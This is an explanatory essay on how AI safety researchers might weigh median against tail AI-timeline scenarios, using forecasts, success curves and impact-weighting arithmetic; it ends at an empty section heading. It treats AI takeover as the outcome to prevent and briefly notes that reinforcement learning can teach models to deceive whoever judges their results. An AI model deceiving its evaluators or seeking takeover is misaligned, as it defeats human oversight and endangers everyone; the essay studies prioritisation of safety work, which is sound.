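# Median or tail scenarios: where AI safety work makes the most difference

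## What is the choice between median and tail scenarios?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Much of the technical work is on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. People in the field do not know when AI will match the best human experts, how fast it will improve after that, or how hard alignment will be, and the usefulness of most projects depends on the answers. For example, ten years of basic theory would be of little use if the decisive systems arrive in 2028, while a patch for today's chatbots may not help much if those systems arrive in 2045 and work on different principles.

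The obvious choice is to plan for the middle of the range of scenarios, but one can instead plan for a less likely scenario in which one's work would make more difference. The AI security researcher Jeffrey Ladish posed a version of this question in *When you plan according to your AI timelines* (2023). In the field, "timelines" means a probability distribution over when AI will have transformative effects. Ladish tentatively favored giving more weight to the middle of those futures in which alignment succeeds. This lengthened the planning horizon, because Ladish thought that in most successful futures people had bought extra time.

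### The terms

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it. If a team publishes a test that catches AI models lying, and another lab would have published the same test eight months later, the team's counterfactual impact is eight extra months of use.

Suppose a hundred researchers together cut the chance of a disaster from 30% to 20%, an average of a tenth of a percentage point each. Someone deciding whether to join them needs to know the marginal effect, which is how much one more researcher would reduce the chance. That could be much less than the average if the others have taken the easy problems, or much more if the group is one person short of a working result.

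A scenario is a description of how AI development might go, with a probability attached, such as "an American company automates its own research in 2028 and no government intervenes, 5%". Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, because it is one more thing that can turn out false. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, a forecaster, said that vague statements are likelier to come true, but that working a story out in detail has value even when that particular story is improbable. The interview is about *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), the best-known scenario in the field. A "median scenario" is in the middle on one measure, usually the date, and may still be very unlikely as a complete story.

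Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to 2028, 15% to 2029 and 5% to each of the thirteen years from 2030 to 2042. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the year by which the total probability reaches 50%, is 2032. A tail is a range of years far from the middle, in this case the early 2040s.

Leverage is how much a unit of effort improves the outcome if a particular scenario happens. A year spent on detecting sabotage by AI systems has no leverage in a world where no AI system ever attempts sabotage, however probable that world is.

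### Three kinds of tail

People who say that safety work should "focus on the tails" can mean different things. One meaning is an improbable date or speed, such as expert-level AI arriving next year or not before 2070, or AI going from human level to far beyond it within weeks.

Another kind of tail scenario involves an improbable level of difficulty. Someone might give a 10% chance that ordinary training methods will align superhuman systems with hardly any new research, and another 10% chance that no method found in time will work. Neither possibility implies that such systems will arrive early or late. Alignment could be very hard in 2028 or very easy in 2060, and a reason to prepare for early AI, such as the fact that few others are doing so, is not a reason to assume that alignment is very hard.

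People also use "tail" for outcomes with extreme stakes, such as human extinction, whatever their probability. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The eruption is less likely than not, but the mayor would be irresponsible to ignore it. Some forecasters do not consider an AI catastrophe improbable. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI companies were not on track to align an AI able to replace their best researchers, and that such an AI was probably about a year away. For someone who believes this, work on the catastrophe is also work on the median scenario.

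High stakes alone do not create leverage, either. The mayor cannot stop the eruption, so the leverage comes from being able to move people out of the way.

### Why a single date misleads

Forecasters have put many more numbers on dates than on the difficulty of alignment, so dates best illustrate what a "median scenario" leaves out. Ord's volcano comes from *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Its main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord reported it in March 2026, the distribution peaked in 2028, but with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

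The peak and the median differ because the distribution is skewed. AI cannot arrive in the past, so the early probability is concentrated in a few years, while the late probability is spread over decades. Neither number conveys this shape. Someone who hears "2030" will probably take it to mean within a year or two of that date, but Kokotajlo put 10% on arrival within about a year and 10% on a wait of more than 25 years.

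Ord also divided the same distribution by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely, but a planner who treated it as certain would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord's own distribution is even broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

*AI 2027* suffered from this confusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues set the story in their modal year, and in November 2025 they added a note saying that their medians had been somewhat later. One of them, Scott Alexander, had suggested at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that readers think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning faster than about four in five of the courses events might take. Many readers still took it for a flat prediction. When Kokotajlo later pushed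 back his dates, The Washington Post compared his old mode with his new median, as his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years, and the mismatched comparison adds another year to that shift.

### How far apart the forecasts lie

Two more recent forecasts show the range. One is the November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, also from the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events).

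| Forecast | Milestone | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, reported by Ord, March 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
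| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, June 2026 | AI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | If before 2100: median 2050, 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

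The milestones differ in ways that do not all push the dates in the same direction. The institute's panel had a lower bar for skill than Kokotajlo (a 90th-percentile professional instead of a top expert) and still gave much later dates. But its question added conditions on price and on sale to the public, and it asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which could be some time after it was built. The 2050 median is also conditional on the milestone coming before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the unconditional median falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is only rough because the figures are medians of separate answers. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

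There is some reason to discount the panel's late dates. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. It found that superforecasters had predicted some of the slowest progress, and that experts had done better but still predicted too little. Being wrong about 18 months does not prove that a forecaster is wrong about 2050.

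The early dates are not stable either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. Then METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In March Kokotajlo had put at most a 27% chance on AI that beats experts arriving before 2028. In November the group put 35–65% on nearly the same event, so a scenario that had been in the early tail was now close to the median.

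Others moved less. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of an AI able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Ord, interviewed by Rob Wiblin in July for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) opens with Wiblin admitting to having researched a video on why timelines were lengthening just as the mood shifted toward shorter ones.

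One expert's distribution, even a broad one, is therefore too narrow to plan on, because it leaves out the disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) split the variation in the institute's forecasts across all its questions and found that about half came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts.

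It also matters which event a planner is forecasting. Mowshowitz lists several events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the arrival of an AI system with given abilities, a visible AI takeover, and the "point of no return" after which human decisions can no longer change the result. The last is the deadline for safety work, because work that produces results after it can't affect the outcome. The point of no return may not fall in the same year as any milestone in the table.

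### A small example

Suppose a researcher believes that one scenario has an 80% chance of being real and another 20%. In the likely scenario a year of the researcher's work would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.01 percentage points. In the unlikely one, where the work has ten times the leverage, it would raise it by 0.1 points. Suppose too that work aimed at one scenario is useless in the other. Then:

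- a year aimed at the likely scenario is worth 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 points;
- a year aimed at the unlikely scenario is worth 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 points.

A year of work aimed at the unlikely scenario is worth two and a half times as much as a year aimed at the likely one. This is the simplest case of weighting each scenario by its probability times its leverage. The likely scenario is four times as probable, so the unlikely one is the better target only if work on it has more than four times the leverage. With three times the leverage, the year aimed at the unlikely scenario would be worth only 0.006 points, and the researcher should stay with the likely one. The choice therefore depends on the ratio of leverage between the two scenarios, which no forecasting panel estimates.

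The result also depends partly on the assumption that nothing carries over from one scenario to the other. If a year aimed at the likely scenario kept more than 60% of the full effect in the unlikely one, it would be the better choice.

The researcher should still believe that the likely scenario has an 80% chance of happening. Work on the other scenario therefore has an 80% chance of preparing for something that doesn't happen.

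### Why savings are a different matter

The planning weights don't apply when the same researcher decides how much to put into a pension. The unlikely scenario got its weight from how much the work would change the outcome for everyone, and a pension doesn't affect when AI arrives or whether it is safe. The pension decision depends on how probable each scenario is and how much the money would matter to the researcher in it. There is little reason to save for a world in which AI has made everyone rich or killed everyone, but there is strong reason to save for an ordinary retirement in 2060, and even a modest chance of such a retirement may justify the contributions.

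A field also faces risk differently from a household planning for retirement. The household has only one retirement and can't average its outcome with anyone else's. A field can put a hundred people on an improbable scenario and judge the result by the total from all its work, because other people are working on the other scenarios.

In February 2024, Kokotajlo drew a practical conclusion from a median forecast, in a remark the AI Futures Project has since reprinted: "I expect to need the money sometime in the next 3 years". Kokotajlo's reason was a 50% chance of human-level AI by about then. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030, and by that November the group's forecasts had moved most of the way back. Researchers can change projects when forecasts shift like this, but a household can't recover a pension it has already spent.

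## At what odds of success does extra effort change the most?

The researcher in the last example knew how much a year of work would add in each scenario. Real planners have to estimate this, and many start from how likely success already looks. Extra work changes little if the world will almost certainly solve the problem anyway, or if the problem is almost certainly hopeless. It changes the most near even odds under one assumption about how effort produces success, but well below even odds under another that fits much research better.

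A problem's success curve shows how the probability of solving it depends on the total effort put into it. Leverage is the slope of that curve at the amount of effort the world will put in.

### The logistic curve

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. They are zero at a 50% chance, negative below it and positive above it. Suppose that every unit of effort x adds the same amount, k, to the log-odds, wherever they start:

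ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + kx

Here P is the probability of success and b is the log-odds with no effort at all. Plotting P against x gives an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve. Differentiating both sides gives (dP/dx) / (P(1 − P)) = k, and therefore:

dP/dx = kP(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is 0.25 at a 50% chance, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. A small amount of effort therefore achieves most at 50%, about 25 times as much as at 1%. For a larger step, such as doubling the odds, the gains are:

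| Chance before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A doubling produces a larger gain at 10% than at 90%, even though the slopes there are equal, because the step is big enough for the slope to change along the way. The curve gets steeper going up from 10% and flatter going up from 90%.

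People in AI safety mostly know the curve from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An investor named Amber asks a security expert, Coral, to help a startup whose drones will buy and sell goods. The startup's boss sees no need to consider security yet. Amber argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that success often doesn't work like that: "The distances are measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points." Coral puts the odds against this project at about 1,000,000 to 1, and says tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1.

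That is a gain of 0.0004 percentage points. Coral contrasts this with a project whose fundamentals give it a 15% chance, where looking for improvements would make sense. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that project's chance from 15% to 47%, a gain about 80,000 times as large.

But the value of the advice also depends on what other people will do. Seven fivefold improvements would bring the drone project's chance of success from one in a million to about 7%, an eighth would bring it to 28%, and a ninth to 66%. The order makes no difference, because each one multiplies the odds by five. If eight other people will deliver their improvements anyway, Coral's advice adds 38 percentage points, and if nobody else will do anything, it adds 0.0004 points. The P in the formula is therefore the chance of success once everyone else has done their part, which can be very different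 from the chance if all work stopped today.

### Counting progress in log-odds

By April 2022, Yudkowsky believed that humanity was so near the bottom of this curve that percentage points could no longer motivate anyone, since even doubling a tiny chance of survival would add very little. He proposed measuring progress in the log-odds of survival instead, a score he called "dignity". In base 2, the unit is a bit, so a project that doubles the odds adds one bit whatever the starting odds.

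People with very different expectations can use this unit together. A researcher who puts survival at 1% and another who puts it at 50% may agree that a new monitoring method would double the odds, although the first expects it to add one percentage point and the second expects it to add 17.

But maximising expected log-odds can mean choosing the plan with the lower probability of survival. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. A cautious plan would raise it to 2% for certain. A bold plan would either raise it to 10% or cut it to 0.1%, with equal probability. The bold plan's average survival probability is 5.05%, about two and a half times the cautious plan's 2%. In log-odds, the cautious plan gains 1.01 bits and the bold plan gains an average of only 0.06, because the fall to 0.1% nearly cancels the rise to 10%.

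Someone who maximised expected log-odds would also have a reason to avoid finding things out. After carrying out the bold plan but before learning the result, they would put the chance of survival at 5.05%. Learning the result would change that to either 10% or 0.1% and lower the expected log-odds by 2.3 bits, even though the world would be no more dangerous.

There is still a case for using log-odds as a short-term score. A gambler who will get many more chances to bet should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling it, because bankruptcy would rule out all the later bets. Similarly, a field that expects many more chances to multiply its odds has reason to protect the odds it already has. When no more chances are coming, that reason is gone, and the bold plan is better. Yudkowsky also warned people not to plan as if a more hopeful world were certain, but he did consider the slope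 when deciding how hard to work. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed to be around 50% and was now trying a little less hard.

Alignment may not be at the bottom of the curve. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky in *Success without dignity* (2023). Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field never grew and made no surprising discoveries, and concluded that marginal effort was at its most valuable. If a unit of effort moves the log-odds by the same amount at either starting point, it adds about 90 times as many percentage points to the chance of success at 10% as at 0.1%.

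Karnofsky argued mostly that nobody had shown doom to be likely. He considered three main reasons for expecting a takeover and found each plausible but less than 50% likely. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because together such reasons can still make a takeover likely. If the three were independent, each had a 40% chance of being right, and any one would be enough for a takeover, the chance of avoiding one would be about 22%, which is still above Karnofsky's 10% and well above the bottom of the curve. One of his reasons for hope has since weakened. In early 2023 the most capable models had received only a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results and can teach it to deceive whoever judges those results. Karnofsky guessed that this would get worse, and AI companies have since used far more of it.

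### Problems of unknown difficulty

The logistic curve also implies a level of uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Suppose a problem has a fixed difficulty D: people solve it once they have spent D units of effort and get nothing from it before then. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used this simplification in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). The probability of success at total effort x is then the probability that D is no larger than x. An extra year of work makes the difference only if D falls within the effort added that year, so leverage depends on how much probability a person assigns to that range.

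A logistic curve corresponds to a bell-shaped belief about D. For example, someone might think a problem will take about 10,000 researcher-years, with an 80% chance of 8,000 to 12,000. Engineers can often make such estimates for a bridge. Cotton-Barratt was interested in problems whose difficulty people don't know even to the nearest power of ten, such as economical fusion power or a concrete description of human values. His rough test was that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability.

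The simplest way to model it is to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from the easiest plausible difficulty, a, to the hardest, b. Within that range:

P = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

dP/dx = 1 / (x ln(b/a))

Every doubling of total effort x then adds the same amount to the chance of success, and the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/x. The first units after effort reaches a add the most.

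A second researcher thinks the problem could need anything from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. That range spans four orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra researcher-year adds 0.011 points when the total is 1,000, where the chance is 25%, and a tenth of that when the total is 10,000, where the chance is 50%. The first researcher, whose estimate is narrower, would also give even odds at 10,000, but would expect an extra year to add 0.027 points, about 25 times as much.

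These estimates are made before the work starts. If 10,000 researcher-years have gone by without a solution, the second researcher can rule out the lower half of the range, and an extra year is worth twice as much as it looked in advance. The value of an extra year still falls roughly as 1/x as total effort grows, until the total approaches the upper limit. Cotton-Barratt obtained the same 1/x rule by assuming a power-law distribution for the difficulty of problems about which people know nothing, and used the rule in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) to compare work on early and late AI.

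If returns are logarithmic, how little others are doing about a problem matters more than how tractable it is. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post, starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and the post argues that few solvable problems are that intractable. A problem ten times more tractable than the first would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling. The effect of a doubling therefore varies by a factor of about 100 at most. The number of recruits needed to double a field can vary much more, from 50 for a field of 50 people to 50,000 for a field of 50,000.

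The post's evidence comes from mathematics, where the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially while the share of conjectures they prove each year has stayed about constant. That fits logarithmic returns, but the evidence covers many problems together and predates AI systems that prove major theorems. A sequel by Cotton-Barratt extended the rule from single problems to whole fields. People can solve a field's easier problems first, so its actual output can show logarithmic returns. For a single problem, the smooth curve describes only what people should expect beforehand, because the actual result is one sudden step from unsolved to solved.

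Logarithmic returns are a default assumption for people who know very little about a problem, and learning more can overturn it. One reader of the 2022 post gave the example of COVID vaccines. Going from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced an appreciable chance of success, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. Alignment may have fixed costs too. If making a system safe requires retraining it for $5 billion, the first million dollars will not buy a small chance of doing so, though it may pay for research that persuades someone to spend the rest.

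### Where the steepest point lies

Both models came up in the comments under a 2014 post by Cotton-Barratt and Ord about the speed of AI progress. A reader asked whether their advice depended on where alignment stood on an S-shaped success curve. Cotton-Barratt replied that such a curve was plausible if its horizontal axis showed effort on a log scale, but that extra effort would then probably be most valuable to the left of the middle. He thought people would need a very good understanding of the problem, and good reason to trust that understanding, to justify the same shape on an ordinary scale.

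One family of curves covers both situations:

P = x^k / (x^k + c^k)

Here c is the effort that gives an even chance of success. The odds are (x/c)^k, so doubling the effort multiplies them by 2^k. (In the logistic curve, k was the effect of one more unit of effort, and here it measures the response to a proportional increase.) The slope is:

dP/dx = (k/x) × P(1 − P)

This slope is the logistic hump multiplied by Cotton-Barratt's 1/x, which shifts the steepest point to the left. Setting the derivative of the slope to zero gives k(1 − 2P) = 1, so the steepest point is at P = (k − 1)/(2k).

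The value of k depends on how precisely people know the problem's difficulty. The table's second column shows how many times harder the problem is at the 90th percentile of their estimate than at the 10th.

| k | 90th percentile of difficulty divided by 10th | Chance of success where effort counts most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0% |
| 2 | 9 | 25% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 33% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 45% |

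As k grows, the probability of success at which extra effort helps most approaches 50%. When k is 1 or less, the curve has no steep middle, and the first unit of effort is the most valuable. Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance, that no tenfold range contains more than 30% of the probability, requires k to be about 0.54 or less. So the rule that effort matters most at even odds applies only if someone can estimate the difficulty to within a factor of two or so, and I know of nobody in AI safety who can.

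A low chance of success affects leverage differently depending on whether the scenario leaves little time for work or poses an unusually hard problem. Suppose k = 2 and, in a baseline scenario, the problem needs 10,000 researcher-years for a 50% chance of success and gets that many. An extra researcher-year then adds 0.0050 percentage points. If AI arrives sooner and the same problem gets 3,333 researcher-years, the chance of success falls to 10%, but an extra year adds slightly more, 0.0054 points. If the problem still gets 10,000 researcher-years but is three times as hard, the chance is also 10%, and an extra year adds only 0.0018 points.

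The 1/x in the slope causes the shift to the left, so the shift appears only when scenarios differ in how much effort they will receive. When scenarios will receive equal effort and differ only in difficulty, 1/x is the same for all of them, and even odds are again the best place to work.

### Even odds that leave little to change

All these slopes assume that a planner's uncertainty about difficulty has a single peak. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) considers the case of two peaks, beginning with the example of a bill before a city council. In one version, the council members are undecided, and a campaigner gives the bill a 50% chance. In the other, most members will follow the mayor, who has probably already decided, but the campaigner doesn't know which way. The campaigner again gives the bill a 50% chance, but lobbying the members is much less likely to affect the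 vote.

To put numbers on this, the essay distinguishes a person's credence from an underlying chance. For the future of civilisation, the underlying chance is roughly the share of futures that would go well if one could run today's world many times with tiny variations. Suppose that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds equally far whatever the underlying chance P may be. Expected leverage is then proportional to the average of P(1 − P), and if m is the average of P:

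average of P(1 − P) = m(1 − m) − variance of P

The first term is what a planner would get from the 50% credence alone, and the variance is the reduction from not knowing which kind of world this is. If P is 50% in every possible world, the variance is zero and the average of P(1 − P) is 0.25. If P is 99.9% in half the worlds and 0.1% in the other half, the credence is still 50%, but P(1 − P) is about 0.001 in every world, so effort is worth about 250 times less.

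Low credences have the same ambiguity. A 10% chance of a good future, the example in the forum summary of *Is flourishing predetermined?*, could mean that the outcome depends on what people do. It could also mean 90% confidence that the future is doomed and 10% confidence that it is safe, in which case extra effort would change little.

However, a 250-fold penalty requires almost complete confidence that the outcome is settled. If a tenth of the probability moves to worlds with a 50% chance of success, and the rest is split evenly between 99.9% and 0.1%, the average of P(1 − P) rises to 0.026. That is about a tenth of the maximum, and 97% of it comes from the worlds at 50%. Forethought's own estimates gave an even smaller penalty, about 60%. It put most of the probability on chances of success close to zero, about 10% on chances between 10% and 95%, and a little near certainty. Fin Moorhouse,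 who wrote the essay, was struck by how small the penalty was for a distribution that looked almost totally predetermined.

That figure is for work on flourishing, which the essay defines as reaching a mostly great future once humanity has survived. The penalty for work on survival was smaller, because there is some evidence against both extremes. Nuclear near misses suggest that survival is not guaranteed, and a world that stopped developing dangerous technology would have a fairly clear way to survive. The correction roughly doubled the estimated value of work on survival relative to work on flourishing. Moorhouse considered even this change small, given how uncertain the inputs were.

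The calculation also assumes that effort shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every world, and Forethought warns that the shift can vary enormously, even within one problem. The campaigner who gets nowhere with the council members might do better with the mayor. In AI safety, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that clear evidence that alignment is impossible would make an enforced pause in AI development the only rational course. A campaign for a pause has its own success curve, and could have a 30% chance of working in a world where technical research has a 0.1% chance.

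## How should probability and leverage be combined?

A success curve shows what an action would achieve in one scenario. To compare scenarios, a planner also needs to know how likely each one is, and sometimes how much success would be worth in it. Impact weighting multiplies these factors together:

planning weight = probability × leverage × stakes

Leverage depends on the action being considered. Stakes are the difference in value between success and failure in the scenario. When stakes are about the same in every scenario, the planner can leave them out, as the researcher choosing between an 80% and a 20% scenario did. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, follows the same rule but counts stakes as part of leverage.

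### The same forecast under different rules

Suppose a planner thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving early, a 50% chance of arriving in the middle of the range and a 20% chance of arriving late. They put the risk of disaster at 60% if AI comes early, 30% in the middle case and 10% if it comes late. If effort raises the log-odds of success by the same amount in every scenario, leverage is proportional to P(1 − P), the slope of the logistic curve, where P is the probability of success.

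| | Early AI | Middle | Late AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Risk of disaster | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| P(1 − P) | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Probability × P(1 − P) | 0.072 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Share of planning weight | 37% | 54% | 9% |
| Share when conditioning on survival | 18% | 54% | 28% |
| Share when conditioning on disaster | 51% | 43% | 6% |

Someone who plans only for the median scenario looks at the middle column and ignores the other 46% of the weight.

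In this example, the median scenario also has the largest weight, so someone who could prepare for only one scenario would choose it under either rule. The rules could easily disagree, though. If early and middle AI each had a 40% probability, the median would still fall in the middle scenario, but early AI would have the larger weight, 0.096 against 0.084.

Ladish had proposed departing from the median in a different way, by planning for the middle of the futures in which alignment succeeds. He gave a 70% chance that AI more powerful than human civilisation would arrive within 20 years, but his rough guess at the median for the successful futures was about 30 years. In more than 80% of the successes, he expected people to have gained more than five years, perhaps by agreeing to hold off building such systems or by using a limited, partly aligned AI to negotiate for more time.

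Planning this way means conditioning on survival. The planner multiplies each scenario's probability by its chance of avoiding disaster, which gives 0.12, 0.35 and 0.18 in the example, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Compared with impact weighting, this triples late AI's share to 28% and halves early AI's share.

A commenter on *When you plan according to your AI timelines* proposed the P(1 − P) formula as a replacement, objecting that conditioning on success favours the scenarios with the least risk, where there is little left to do. The commenter added that one might as well condition on failure, since those are the worlds where help is most needed. Conditioning on failure, shown in the last row of the table, has the opposite fault of favouring worlds that may be beyond help.

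The rows differ because the formula includes both the chance of survival and the chance of disaster. Multiplying each survival share by the risk that remains in that scenario, then rescaling, gives the planning weights. The average risk across the survival shares is 30%. Early AI has twice that risk, so its share doubles. The middle scenario has the average risk and keeps its 54%, while late AI has a third of the average and drops from 28% to 9%.

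Conditioning on survival does give the right weights for some work. Forethought separates efforts to prevent an AI takeover from efforts to improve the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing coups carried out with AI. Work to improve the future helps only if humanity avoids a takeover, so its leverage is proportional to the chance of survival. If it would add the same amount of value to every surviving future, its planning weights are 18%, 54% and 28%.

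Conditioning on disaster would make sense for an emergency shutdown system that stopped one in twenty disasters in every scenario. But Ladish was asking about alignment strategy, and there is no reason to think alignment research achieves the most where alignment is already most likely to succeed.

### Conditioning on having influence

Some planners set aside every scenario whose outcome looks settled, whether safe or hopeless, and then plan as if one of the remaining scenarios were certain. This approach ignores how probable the remaining scenarios are.

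Suppose the public's appetite for AI regulation will settle somewhere between 0 and 10, with the probability falling in a straight line from its highest point at 0 to zero at 10. Any law that passes will be too weak if there is too little appetite, while legislators will pass an adequate law without a campaigner's help if there is a great deal of it. Suppose also that the chance of adequate regulation follows a logistic curve with a midpoint of 5 and a steepness of 1.5, so that it is 18% at an appetite of 4 and 82% at 6. A campaign that raises the appetite slightly then increases this chance most at 5, and its effect falls off equally on either side.

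An appetite of 3 has the same leverage as an appetite of 7 but is more than twice as likely, so it gets 2.3 times the planning weight. Multiplying probability by leverage moves the peak from 5 to about 4.8. About 64% of the weight lies between 4 and 6, with 24% below 4 and 12% above 6.

These figures are recalculated because no logistic curve centred on 5 gives both of the results usually quoted for this example, a peak at 4.6 and two thirds of the impact between 4 and 6. A curve that puts the peak at 4.6 leaves only 46% of the impact in that range. Treating 1.5 as the curve's width instead of its steepness moves the peak to 4.2 and leaves 35% in the range.

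A campaigner who conditions on having influence might plan only for an appetite between 4 and 6. That range has a 20% probability, so the campaigner would be preparing for the wrong situation four times out of five. This may still be a good choice, because the range holds 64% of the available influence, but the campaigner should know both percentages when making it.

The campaigner also needs to know whether the whole effort is worthwhile. Shares don't measure this, because they add up to 100% however little influence there is. A card player who values a win at $100 and an early night at $1 should resign once the chance of winning falls below 1%, but will never do so if they think only about the ways they could still win. Likewise, someone choosing between AI safety and another cause needs the total in the fourth row of the table, 0.195, which would be much smaller if the risks were all close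 to 0% or 100%.

Low-leverage scenarios are also worth keeping on the list because their leverage can change. Suppose a team works on a scenario with a 5% probability because it can do nothing about another with a 10% probability. If a discovery then gives the team equal leverage in both, the second scenario has twice the weight of the first, and the team should probably switch. But it may not notice the change if it has dropped the second scenario from its list.

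### Leverage belongs to an action

Replying to Ladish, Jackson Wagner suggested planning for the "marginal" future, balanced between survival and disaster. In such a future, humanity might barely solve alignment in time or barely build the international agreement it needs. Wagner compared this to voting, which is more likely to matter in a close election.

Another commenter accepted the logic but doubted that it would help anyone who wanted a single future to plan for. Which futures are marginal depends on the strategy and on what other people do, so nobody can identify one concrete future as the marginal one. For example, if the technical problem were nearly hopeless but a treaty were one vote short of passing, that future would be marginal for a diplomat but not for an engineer.

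In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that if transformative AI is two years away, there is no point in starting a European alternative to the leading American projects. If it is ten years away, he said, the European project could be the most important thing to work on. Someone deciding whether to start it should therefore give very little weight to the two-year scenario, however probable it is. The same scenario may deserve the most weight from someone who can test next year's models for dangerous behaviour.

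Leverage also depends on the type of resource. Forethought judged that people who can start work immediately on preventing a takeover have the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated within a few years. It judged that donors have the most leverage if this happens closer to ten years from now, because money is hard to spend well when there is no time to recruit and train people. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, it tentatively placed the greatest leverage more than ten years away. These judgements cover only leverage, which still has to be multiplied by the probability of each scenario. But a researcher and a donor who agree on all the probabilities and want the same outcome can have good reasons to plan for different decades.

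One participant in the thread objected that the "you" whose influence counts might be a person, a group, or a person at one particular moment, each with different abilities. People will therefore try to save different possible worlds, and their plans may interfere with each other. Ord has a similar worry, that safety advocates might sacrifice their principles to please whichever companies are in the lead. That could help if AI arrives while those companies are still ahead, but it could also damage the advocates' standing with everyone else, which colleagues planning for the 2030s will need.

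Most actions also work in more than one scenario, so a planner has to compare actions rather than scenarios. The value of an action is the sum, over the scenarios, of probability times leverage times stakes. With the probabilities in the table, a security measure that cuts the risk of disaster by three percentage points if AI comes early, and does nothing otherwise, is worth 0.9 points. A monitoring method that cuts the risk by one point in every scenario is worth a full point. The monitoring method is the better choice, even though the security measure offers the largest gain in any single scenario.

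### Actions that change which scenario happens

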